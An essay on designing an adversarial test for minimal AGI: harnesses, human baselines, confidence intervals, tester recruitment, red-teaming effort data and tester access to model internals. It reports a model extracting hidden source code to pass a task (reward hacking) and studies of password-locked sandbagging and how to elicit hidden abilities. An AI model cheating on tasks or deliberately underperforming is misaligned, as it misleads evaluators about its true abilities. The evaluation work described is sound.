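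In July 2026, OpenAI argued for keeping a model's reasoning between actions, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company uses both settings in its own products, and people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

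OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the company had declared the AGI era based on that score, when the benchmark's own software gave 62.7%.

In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, an interview from before Astra's release, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt suggests a dividing line that helps settle the dispute. He draws it at the API, the interface through which customers reach a model. Anything a company builds behind the API for general use counts as part of the model, but instructions written in front of it to help with these particular games do not. Preserved reasoning and condensed histories are general features of OpenAI's API, so by Kamradt's line the 99.9% is a fair score for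 the system.

This is also the right reading for Legg's test, because the claim is about a system that people can use. The developer should name one harness before the search, use it for every task, and leave out instructions written for particular tasks. A failure counts only if it occurs with that harness. Failures with a simpler harness can still help testers decide what to try. For example, if a model does badly whenever it loses its stored reasoning, testers might try tasks that last longer than the storage does.

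### Equal tools and senses

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could run its own code. For a maze game with moving guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Burnell and colleagues' rule of equal tools guards against this mismatch. In the adversarial phase, the opposite mismatch is more dangerous. If people can use pencil and paper but the model can't keep notes, the tester may report a failure that notes would have prevented. The system must therefore have some form of every tool the people had.

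The same applies to input format. People playing ARC-AGI-3 see a grid of coloured squares, while the models in OpenAI's comparison received each frame as text. The technical report argues that the format isn't what limits models, because Opus 4.6 did well on one game once it had a good strategy. That shows a model can play from text, but it might still play better from a picture. If a system accepts both formats, a tester should try both and count the task as failed only if the system fails with each.

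People can also score lower when they don't get a good look at the image. Kang and colleagues asked 153 people questions about 960 images under four conditions. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 models beat people in the first of these conditions, but only six did in the second.

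On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people averaged at most 60.6%, but the benchmark's published human score is 98.95%. The participants couldn't zoom in, and Kang and colleagues suspect some details were too small to see on the screen. They recommend showing the question first, letting people take their time, and letting them zoom when details matter. A tester who wants to know what people can do should follow that advice, and also check that the software doesn't shrink the image before the model receives it.

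### A worked example

Suppose a tester suspects that a model can't follow a ball hidden under one of four identical cups as someone shuffles them in a short video. The model has failed several times, so this is a candidate failure. The organisers have already set the threshold for "typically" at 80% and the minimum gap at 20 percentage points. They require the confidence intervals, not just the measured rates, to meet both.

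A colleague films ten new videos. Fifty people watch one video each, five people per video, and the model makes four separate attempts at each video. Forty-six of the 50 people choose the right cup (92%), and the model is right in 12 of its 40 attempts (30%).

A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a measured success rate p in n attempts, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

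where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For people, this gives about 81% to 97%, so the whole interval is above the 80% threshold. For the model, it gives about 18% to 45%. The measured gap is 62 points, and a related method that combines the two intervals puts the true gap between about 43 and 75 points. Both conditions hold, so this is a failure case. In fact, with four cups to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the model may be doing no better than that.

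The result for people is closer to the threshold than it looks. If 45 of them had succeeded instead of 46, their interval would have started at about 79%, and the organisers would have had to test more people before they could confirm the failure. The rule should specify how many more, or the tester could keep adding people until the result confirmed the failure.

The model's 40 attempts may also contain less information than 40 independent ones. If the model was right all four times on three of the videos and wrong all four times on the other seven, the tester effectively has ten results, and the interval for three successes in ten is about 11% to 60%. That is still well below the interval for people, so the verdict doesn't change.

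### Why the colleague filmed new videos

A search picks out the tasks on which the model did worst, and some of those results are bad luck. Repeating the attempts shows which ones, as it does in the battery.

Repeating a task doesn't help when the tester has tuned it to make the model fail. A tester may reword a question 30 times before the model gets it wrong, and the model may then get that exact wording wrong every time. The model may be unable to reason about the subject, or it may just be reacting oddly to one phrase. New versions of the question can help show which. Someone other than the tester should write them from a description of the task, without trying them on the model first, because anyone who kept only the versions the model failed would be selecting for failure again.

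*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends varying ARC puzzles in ways that either preserve or alter the structure that matters, then checking whether the solver's behaviour changes accordingly. In the cup task, new colours and camera angles should not change the answer, but one extra swap should.

If the model succeeds on the new videos, the original description was too broad. Perhaps the model loses track only when the cups are transparent. The tester may then propose that narrower task, with new videos and a new group of people. The tester can't keep narrowing the task indefinitely, because a description that fits only one video no longer describes a kind of task people can do.

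### Disputed cases

*Trick wording.* When critics objected that people would also get the car-wash question wrong, Opper arranged for 10,000 people to answer it, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. The question would count as something people typically get right under a 70% threshold, but not under an 80% one. A more informative test would ask plainly whether the car has to be at the car wash. If a model still fails, the trick wording doesn't explain the failure. If it succeeds, the tester has found wording that also misleads more than a quarter of people.

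In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one line look longer. People who judge by eye usually get it wrong, so a model that makes the same mistake hasn't failed at something people typically get right. A tester could redraw the figure so that one line really is much longer. If people see this at once but the model still answers that the lines are equal, as they are in the famous version, the redrawn figure would be a good candidate failure. The organisers should exclude questions about which line *looks* longer, because those are about human experience.

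Errors on inputs built to confuse a machine are a borderline case. Someone with access to a model's weights can calculate tiny changes to a photograph that make the model mistake a cat for something else, while people see no difference. This could count as a failure because people still recognise the cat. But nobody can run the same calculation on a human brain, so people never face an attack of equal strength.

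Requiring fresh variants offers a compromise. If the model fails only on images computed from its weights, the organisers can record a security weakness without failing the system. If a printed pattern fools the model in any new photograph, that counts as a failure case. This compromise leaves a real difference between people and machines out of the verdict. Organisers who find that unacceptable can decide before the search to count failures on computed images too.

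Language models have trouble with spelling and with small changes to a text because they receive text in chunks called tokens, not letter by letter. Burnell and colleagues hold that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. By that standard, a test can fairly include scrambled words that most people can still read, even though tokens cause the difficulty.

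If 30% of people can solve a puzzle and the model never does, the model is worse than people at it, but the puzzle doesn't count because most people can't solve it either. Testers can sometimes make such a task usable by changing what counts as success. For example, hardly anyone can say exactly how many sweets are in a jar, but if 90% of people can guess within a factor of two, testers can count any guess in that range as a success. A model that is regularly out by a factor of ten then fails at something people can typically do.

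### Objections to the human bar

Marcus thinks Legg lowered the standard for AGI. In 2023, Legg posted that AGI would beat typical people at "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do" and was not far off. Marcus replied that this "drops the basketball rim from 10 feet to 7". About 18 months earlier, he had offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive. Two of the bet's five criteria were beyond ordinary untrained people, and he said the field had found them reasonable. He argued that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human at arithmetic, and that an AGI should be as dependable as a calculator.

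Legg replied in the same post that critics were now setting a bar most humans wouldn't pass. His later test is also stricter than the 2023 wording in one respect, because it doesn't allow the exceptions that "virtually all" does. It can even require dependability where people are dependable, through tasks like the run of 20 questions. But Marcus is right about long multiplication. Most people would struggle to do it in their heads, so a system could be just as bad at it and still pass. Calling a system minimal AGI only compares it with people, so a buyer who needs a reliable tool has to test its reliability separately.

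Marcus returned to the subject in 2026 in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that success on a fixed or curated set of tasks isn't evidence of general intelligence. Legg largely agrees with him on this point, which is why the test doesn't end with the battery of tasks.

A more radical objection is that humans aren't general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that evolution made people good at the narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see their blind spots. The paper gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player in history but is poor at chess compared with a computer. On this view, a test built around human abilities can't test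 generality, and it ignores useful things that no human can do.

Hassabis and Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain, like an ideal computer, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

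Legg's test doesn't depend on who is right about this, because it uses human abilities as its standard, and that standard doesn't have to cover every possible ability. If Goldfeder and colleagues are correct, "general" is a poor name for what the test measures, but it would still be informative if a team searched for months and found nothing that people can typically do and the machine can't.

Their more troubling complaint is that any definition based on what a system can do commits evaluators to an endless list of benchmarks. They argue that a definition based on learning has a natural measure, which is how quickly the system adapts to a new task. Legg avoids the endless list by giving people a limited time to search for failures. The test can also cover learning, as long as the rule allows tasks that take some practice. For example, a tester could invent a card game, explain it to people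 and to the system in the same words, and count how many rounds each needs before playing sensibly.

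## Choosing the testers and setting the time budget

Legg did not say who should be on the team, and no published study appears to cover the exact job he gave it. The nearest evidence comes from adversarial question writing and red-teaming. In adversarial question writing, people try to write questions that a model will get wrong and a person will get right. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make an AI system do something harmful. Question writing is closer to Legg's test, but red-teaming has better records of how much effort it takes to find a failure.

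### Who should search

Defeating a model and writing questions people can answer are different skills. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) describes a competition in which 12 teams wrote trivia questions to defeat AI systems. In the trivia experts' sets, 57% of the questions were acceptable, compared with 38% in the college students' sets. The experts knew the trivia convention that questions should be specific and have few possible answers.

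Eight human teams and four AI systems then tried to answer 184 of the questions. All four systems failed on 163 of them, but every human team also failed on 73 of those. Some of the human teams failed on the other 90. So 45% of the questions that all four systems failed on would have been useless in Legg's test, and the rest would have needed a check on how many people could answer them. One question that was hard for both humans and AI systems was what colour Real Madrid wore in the 2017 Champions League final.

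The leading specialists Hassabis would choose are likely to make this mistake more often, because long practice makes it harder to remember what beginners find easy. Someone who knows a lot about ordinary abilities is more useful for this job. For example, a primary-school teacher has watched hundreds of children learn to tell the time and knows which steps nearly everyone masters.

A team of ten could look like this:

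| Group | What they add | Likely weakness | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced model users | Know what recent models still get wrong, and can recognise a fault in the harness | Go back to famous tricks that developers have already fixed | 3 |
| Cognitive psychologists | Can isolate one ability and measure people on it | Rely on published laboratory tasks that models have seen in training | 2 |
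| Puzzle and game designers | Invent new rules and notice where beginners get stuck | Make tasks interesting by making them hard | 2 |
| Members of the public | Know tasks from jobs and home life that researchers rarely see | Need time to learn how models behave | 2 |
| Subject specialists | Notice subtle errors in their own field | Choose tasks that most people can't do | 1 |

The numbers are a judgement, and other splits would be reasonable. The low completion rates for many ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that designers misjudge how easy their tasks are for other people, so they need to try their ideas on a few outsiders before spending days on them.

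*Organization Matters* (2025), a study based on interviews with 15 red-teamers, found that they rarely drew on users' views when assessing harms. Leaving out the public would be odd in a test of what ordinary people can do.

### How finds grow with people and hours

A few testers usually make most of the attempts. When Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers to attack its early models, about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). This was partly because workers could take on as many sets of conversations as they liked, but some were also more effective than others.

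Many people who register for a public contest never take part, so the number of sign-ups is a poor measure of the size of a search. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest in which 504 people registered and 217 took part, a third of whom solved all 11 challenges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that even among the 405 people Anthropic invited to attack its safety filters, most of them experienced, some never became active.

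Because testers differ so much, a small team chosen at random may include no exceptional ones. If one applicant in six is exceptionally good, a team of ten has a 16% chance of including none of them, and a team of 20 has about a 3% chance. Organisers can improve on random choice by running a trial in which applicants search for failures in an older model and earn credit only for tasks that people can do. The trial should last several days. In the *Breaking Guardrails* contest, 39 players solved their first challenge within an hour of the start, but 68 took more than a day.

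More attempts produce more finds, at least in red-teaming. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded over 62,000 times, or about once in 29 attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest of about three weeks, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31. The paper reports that successes rose roughly in line with attempts.

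A team twice as large wouldn't necessarily find twice as many different weaknesses. Contestants can reuse a trick that works, and each reuse counts as another success. Legg's test requires only one failure, so finding more versions of the same failure doesn't change the result.

The time per find also depends heavily on the model. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), crowdworkers wrote questions meant to make several models fail. Against a model with standard training, they took 97 seconds per question, and 21.4% of the questions produced an error that held up when checked, or about one error every eight minutes. Against a model that had also trained on machine-written adversarial questions, they took 113 seconds per question and 6.7% produced a confirmed error, or one every 28 minutes. Finding errors in a system that has passed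 the standard battery should be much harder still.

Searching is tiring, too. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people made 82 attempts in sessions of up to 45 minutes, or about one every 11 minutes per person. Effort was the highest of the six ratings on the workload questionnaire they filled in afterwards. Twenty hours of searching a week is more realistic than 40, with the rest of the time going to designing tasks, trying them on people and writing up results.

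### Tester-weeks, calendar time and queries

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 relying on people and 190 on automation. The time limits they found ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, so a two-month search would be about four times as long as the longest.

A group of 160 people working for one week provides the same 160 tester-weeks as 20 people working for eight weeks, but the two groups would search very differently. The larger group will probably have more initial ideas, while the smaller one has time to learn how the model tends to behave, design a game around a suspected weakness, and improve it if the model succeeds. The longer search suits Legg's purposes better because the battery should already have exposed the obvious failures.

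Calendar time also matters because people have to confirm each failure. If recruiting and testing 50 participants takes ten days, a candidate failure found in the last week can't be confirmed before the search ends. The organisers should accept candidates until the last day and allow a fixed period afterwards to confirm them.

Testers can automate some of their queries. In 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* described an experiment in which one language model wrote half a million test questions for another, more than a human team could write in two months. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. But automated questions can be repetitive. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke more offensive replies, 78% of the questions in one set contained the word "invisible". For Legg's test, each promising question would also have to be tried on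 people. Automation is most useful once a tester has an idea and wants to try 500 versions of it on the model.

The number of queries is a poor measure of computing use, because one attempt at a three-hour game can use more compute than thousands of short questions. If there is only a query limit, the developer may object to long tasks, while a compute limit alone may lead testers to avoid them to save their allowance. Separate allowances for short questions and long sessions work better, and both should be agreed before the search so that the developer can't slow the testers down halfway through.

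The testers' written instructions also matter. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them into 45 versions, then had an AI attacker use them in 22,500 attacks on five models. Both the vaguest and the most specific descriptions of the target produced more successful attacks than those in between. Including examples was associated with more successful attacks, and defining harm explicitly was associated with fewer.

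These results come from programs looking for harmful outputs, so they may not hold for people looking for easy tasks. Even if explicit definitions reduce the number of finds, Legg's testers still need to know exactly what counts as a failure, or they will waste time on tasks that don't qualify. Feffer and colleagues' advice to publish the instructions with the results still applies. If the instructions mention only pictures and games, finding no failures is weak evidence that the system can handle conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the make-up of a red team, its instructions and the number of rounds can change what the team finds.

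### What two months rules out

Learning on the job, one of the weaknesses Legg listed on Google DeepMind's podcast, is hard to test in a short search.

Suppose a tester thinks a model could never become a good office manager. Most people are competent at the job after six months, once they have learned which suppliers deliver late, which colleagues need reminding and which rules nobody follows. The tester might be able to run the model through six months of simulated emails in a week, but the human comparison would still take six months and would finish four months after the search ended.

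More testers and more compute don't shorten the six months each person needs to learn the job. They only let more people learn it, and more copies of the model attempt it, at the same time.

There are two partial solutions. The organisers can start some long human studies well before the search and keep the tasks secret until the model is ready. This works only for tasks that somebody thought of in advance, so it effectively adds them to the standard battery. Testers can also use a task that takes less time to learn. For example, they might invent a small office with its own rules and suppliers that people can learn to run in three days, then see whether the model improves as people do. Failing this short version counts as a real failure, but a model that passes may still be unable to keep learning for half a year, for example because it runs out of room for its notes.

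The organisers should therefore publish the length of the longest task that the testers could have confirmed. If it was two weeks, finding no failures is very weak evidence about skills that take six months to learn.

### A frozen model and secret finds

The model, the harness and the settings must stay the same from the first day of the search to the last confirmation. The developer can record hashes of the weights, the harness and the settings (a hash is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes) and let an outsider check them each week. If the developer's service normally sends some requests to a cheaper model, the developer must switch that off.

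A system that learns from its users may learn freely during a task, since people do too, but it should return to its original state before the next one. Otherwise, the testers' early attempts would train it for their later ones, and two testers would no longer be studying the same system.

The developer also mustn't fix weaknesses during the search, because the test ends in a verdict and a fix could remove a failure before anyone has confirmed it. This restriction goes against normal practice. The red-teamers in *Organization Matters* often alternated between finding risks and fixing them, which makes sense if the goal is a safer product. If the developer has to make an urgent security repair, it should keep a copy of the original system running for the testers.

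The failures that testers find need to stay secret for the same reason. As with the battery's private questions, the weak point is the developer's own servers, so it is safest to run the frozen model on computers that a third party controls. If the developer won't agree, it should at least promise in the contract not to read the logs or train on them until the verdict. The people who provide the human baseline also see the tasks, so they have to agree not to post them online. Each tester should record candidate failures in a dated log that neither the developer nor the other testers can read. After the verdict, the organisers can publish the confirmed failures but keep some unused versions of the tasks for testing later models.

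### Paying for confirmed finds

Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewards volume. In Legg's test, paying testers per attempt would encourage them to submit hundreds of weak ideas, and paying for every model error would encourage trick questions. Any bonus should depend on a confirmed failure, and confirming one requires results from people as well as from the model.

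*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for rewarding question writers on this principle. The score starts with the gap between a skilled person's chance of answering correctly and a skilled model's. It drops if the best human answerers differ widely in their chances of success, which is often a sign of an ambiguous question.

The idea is good, but the formula behind it has a problem in Legg's setting. It estimates the chance of a correct answer as

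P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

where β is the answerer's overall skill, θ is the question's difficulty and γ is how strongly the question rewards skill. If γ is positive, an answerer with more overall skill has a better chance on *every* question. A system that has passed a battery of thousands of tasks may well have more overall skill than most people. The formula then leaves no room for an easy task that people can do and the system can't, which is exactly what the testers are looking for. The organisers should therefore base the bonus on the measured gap between people and the model on that one task.

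Testers need a salary for the full period, plus a bonus for each distinct weakness they find. If bonuses were the only pay, hardly anyone would spend two months testing a very good model, because they would expect to find few weaknesses. Paying only for distinct weaknesses removes the temptation to submit the same failure in slightly different forms.

If the work ends with the first confirmed failure, a salaried tester might hold back a failure to stay employed. The simplest solution is to pay testers for the whole period, even if they find a failure early, and have them keep searching afterwards. The extra searching won't change the verdict, but it will give the developer a fuller list of weaknesses.

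### Independent testers and judges

Testers who own shares in the developer, or hope for a job there, have a reason not to search hard for failures. The developer can pay for the test, but it should give the full amount to an outside organiser before the search starts, with no refund if the result is disappointing.

Rival developers have skilled testers and a strong incentive to find failures, but they would see a competitor's unreleased technology, which few companies will allow. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies worked on a deal to test each other's models, but it collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Former employees of several companies may be easier to recruit, provided they have sold their shares.

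The judges also have to be independent of the testers, since a tester earns a bonus when the judges confirm a failure. The judges should receive a fixed fee and shouldn't know who submitted a task.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft panel

For six months, the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave outside experts the job of judging a claim of AGI. The contract had long said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) recounts how the two companies tried to define that point. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit, a commercial target with no cognitive test.

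Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A lot of money depended on the panel's decision, because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then, or until 2030 if that came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from verification, while Microsoft stood to lose.

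Opposed interests can keep a panel honest if each side has an equal say in choosing its members. But Microsoft and OpenAI didn't reveal who would sit on their panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out. The outlet's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies with the most at stake would in effect decide. The panel would also start work only after OpenAI had declared AGI.

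The panel no longer seems to have a role. In February 2026, the companies said that their definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged. On 27 April, they amended the agreement. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026), and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The full contract isn't public, but none of the published terms now depend on a verdict. There is no sign that the panel ever judged a claim, and Brockman's announcement that September came after the change.

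Organisers of Legg's test can avoid the panel's main weaknesses by naming the judges and publishing the rule for judging failures before the search starts. Someone other than the developer should also be able to request a test.

### A run with 20 testers

Suppose an organiser hires 20 testers for eight weeks, which gives 160 tester-weeks. The testers form two teams of ten, each with the mix of people in the table above. The teams work in separate places, keep separate logs and don't communicate until the search is over. Both get the same instructions, frozen model, harness and amount of compute.

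Splitting the testers into two teams can waste time, because one team may spend a week on an idea that the other has already ruled out. But it lets the organiser see whether both teams find the same weaknesses, which helps in estimating how many they missed. This comparison works only if neither team has had hints from the other.

At 40 hours a week, the testers work 6,400 hours in total. If they spend half of that time making attempts, they can make about 17,000 at the pace of the 45-minute sessions, or about 115,000 if they write a short question every 100 seconds, not counting automated variations. Each tester may send 1,000 short queries per working day, which comes to 800,000 across all testers. Each may also run 100 long sessions of up to eight hours over the whole period.

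The search continues for all eight weeks even if the system fails in the first. The judges then have four more weeks to confirm the remaining candidates. At the earlier estimate of about $640 to test 50 people on a short task, confirming 100 candidates would cost around $64,000 plus participants' bonuses. That is probably much less than the testers' salaries, so the organiser shouldn't save money by testing fewer people.

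## Giving testers access to the model's internals

On Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg said that testers may look inside the system, but he didn't say how deeply. A developer could claim to meet that condition by showing testers the model's written reasoning, or it could go much further and give them the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the training data.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues name the levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word. White-box access covers the whole model and lets the tester retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the model, such as its training data and the developer's own test results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues use similar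 names in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), but put some retraining under grey-box access. Because the labels vary, a contract for Legg's test should list exactly what the testers will get.

Access to the model's internals helps testers choose which tasks to test and understand why the model failed. What counts as a failure still depends on what the frozen system does with its named harness.

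### Outputs

In Legg's example, a model has to count the lines that leave one point in a network diagram. A tester with black-box access can see that the model answers six when the right number is eight, then redraw the diagram with thicker lines or fewer crossings to find the cause. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, since the results show how the system would behave in practice.

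Testers should also get a version of the model without the training and filters that make it refuse requests, so that they can tell whether it can't do a task or is refusing to. OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR (2026).

The main drawback of black-box access is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For example, ten labelled points have 45 pairs, and each pair may or may not have a line between them, which makes about 35 trillion different diagrams. Testers therefore need good reasons for choosing which diagrams to try.

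### Token probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one. If testers can see the probabilities, one query can replace many. Suppose the right answer is a single digit and the model gives it a probability of 62%. A tester who sees only outputs could estimate this probability by asking 40 times, with a standard error of about eight percentage points. Reducing the error to one point would take about 2,400 attempts.

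Probabilities can also reveal a weakness before the model makes many mistakes. The model might assign the right count a probability of 99% with four lines, 90% with six and 65% with eight. It would still usually be right, but the tester would have good reason to try twelve lines.

This shortcut is less useful for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability of the final digit then depends on the reasoning, which differs from one attempt to the next.

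### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and traces from two models that had both scored below 1%. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the traces with it, and checked the findings by hand.

In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions. Its trace showed that it had misunderstood what a click did, but the mistake happened not to matter on that level. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, and the model never recovered from it. A tester who saw only the first result would probably have moved on. A tester who also read the trace could use it to design a new task in which the same misunderstanding leads to failure straight away.

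Testers can also cut a trace short and have the model continue from there. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the model could still have recovered. It calls a failure a "near miss" if the model could have recovered from every point the researchers checked, and a "capability gap" if it couldn't have recovered from any of them. Capability gaps were the most common type of failure at both model sizes in the study. They are also more useful for Legg's testers to pursue, because a model may well get a near miss right on the next attempt.

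Testers can also use traces and activity logs to find false passes. During METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task. A tester who saw only the final answer might have missed this failure. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure. Counting cheating as success raised that estimate to more than 270 hours.

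Traces are still limited evidence, because models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how the models reached them, Casper and colleagues warn. Some developers also withhold traces. GPT-5.5 didn't return any in the standard ARC-AGI-3 tests, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that got the model to describe more explicitly what it was doing.

### Fine-tuning and elicitation

Fine-tuning means training a copy of the model a little further on chosen examples. Testers can use it for elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites METR's work on certain agent tasks, where better elicitation made much more difference than a newer version of the model.

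Most elicitation doesn't require retraining. A tester can reword the question, show a worked example or tell the model to count the lines one at a time. A better harness can also help. OpenAI's harness let GPT-5.6 Sol solve all six levels of one ARC-AGI-3 game.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts don't. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations trained two models to do worse on some tests unless the input contained a password. They then trained copies on a single correct solution from a stronger model, which restored the full hidden performance on the task. One solved physics problem can't teach a model physics, so most of the ability must have been there already. In Legg's test, a model that underperformed on purpose would appear to fail tasks it could do.

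But fine-tuning can also teach the model something new. Oak, one of the two models, scored 13 percentage points below its true ability on a set of hacking challenges, yet fine-tuning it on a single example raised its score by about 35 points. At tic-tac-toe, fine-tuning on one successful game usually produced near-perfect results, because the opponent was predictable and a model could repeat the moves it had seen. Testers should therefore check a fine-tuned copy on tasks where repeating the example doesn't work, such as games against an opponent that varies its moves.

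The organisers have to decide in advance how to score a task that the frozen model fails but a fine-tuned copy can do. The simplest rule is to count only the frozen model's results. If it succeeds on fresh versions of the task after getting the same instructions and examples as people, the earlier failure was due to the prompting and doesn't count. If only retraining helps, the failure counts, because the system that people can use still can't do the task. But the copy's success is a good reason to try more prompts before confirming the failure.

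### Activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Researchers often read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations. For the network diagrams, a tester could record activations for several thousand pictures and train a probe to predict the number of lines.

If the probe gets the count right when the model's answer is wrong, the information is present but the model isn't using it properly. The tester should then try other ways of asking. If the probe can't find the count, the model may have lost the information early. Related tasks, such as reading a family tree or tracing a route on a map, are then worth trying.

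*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes with models' own answers about which abilities a user's request requires. The probes did better, but the models answered only one fixed type of prompt, and other prompts might have drawn out the same information. The experiments also didn't test whether the models use the information the probes found.

A probe may succeed for a trivial reason, for example because diagrams with more lines contain more dark pixels. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* guards against this by comparing each probe with the best method that doesn't use activations. The probe must score at least 0.05 higher than that method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

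Testers can also change activations while the model is running. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that such edits, which leave the weights unchanged, matched fine-tuning at drawing out password-locked abilities on multiple-choice tests. However, edits that worked on models trained to hide an ability didn't work on models only prompted to hide it, and vice versa. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

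### Weights

Testers can use the weights to find likely failures before running the model. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for words and fragments that language models can't repeat. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which has its own token in some models' vocabularies but hardly ever appeared in their training data.

Each token has a row of numbers in the weights. If training rarely uses a token, its input row tends to stay close to zero. Some models use the same rows for input and output, and for those Land and Bartolo measured the distance

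C = 1 − (E · u) / (‖E‖ ‖u‖)

where E is the token's row and u is the average row of tokens known to be unused. A small distance means that the two rows point in nearly the same direction, which makes the token suspicious.

They then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens. A token failed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. In the open model OLMo v1.7, 175 of the 993 tokens they tested failed. When they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens, they found only 191 failures, so using the weights to choose 2% of the tokens had caught 92% of the faulty ones.

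*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) uses a model's weights to look for groups of words that the model saw too often in training. This method is less useful for finding abilities the model lacks.

People can easily copy "SolidGoldMagikarp" from a page, but a model that can't wouldn't necessarily fail Legg's test. If only a few hundred tokens cause trouble, the model will succeed on nearly all fresh versions of the task, such as copying other unusual usernames. The organisers could then record a weakness without failing the system, as with images computed from a model's weights.

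### Training data

Training data can show which everyday skills a model has had little chance to learn. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, started from how people describe pictures. Someone who posts a photo usually writes "a cat and a dog", not "a cat to the left of a dog". People also tend not to mention exact numbers, things that are absent, or what happened before or after.

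The researchers searched large collections of captions for words linked to these four skills, then checked samples by hand to see whether the captions really described them. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection with billions of images, described where things were in relation to one another, while 3.2% contained the word "black". Open-source models scored an average of 54 percentage points below people in tests of the four skills.

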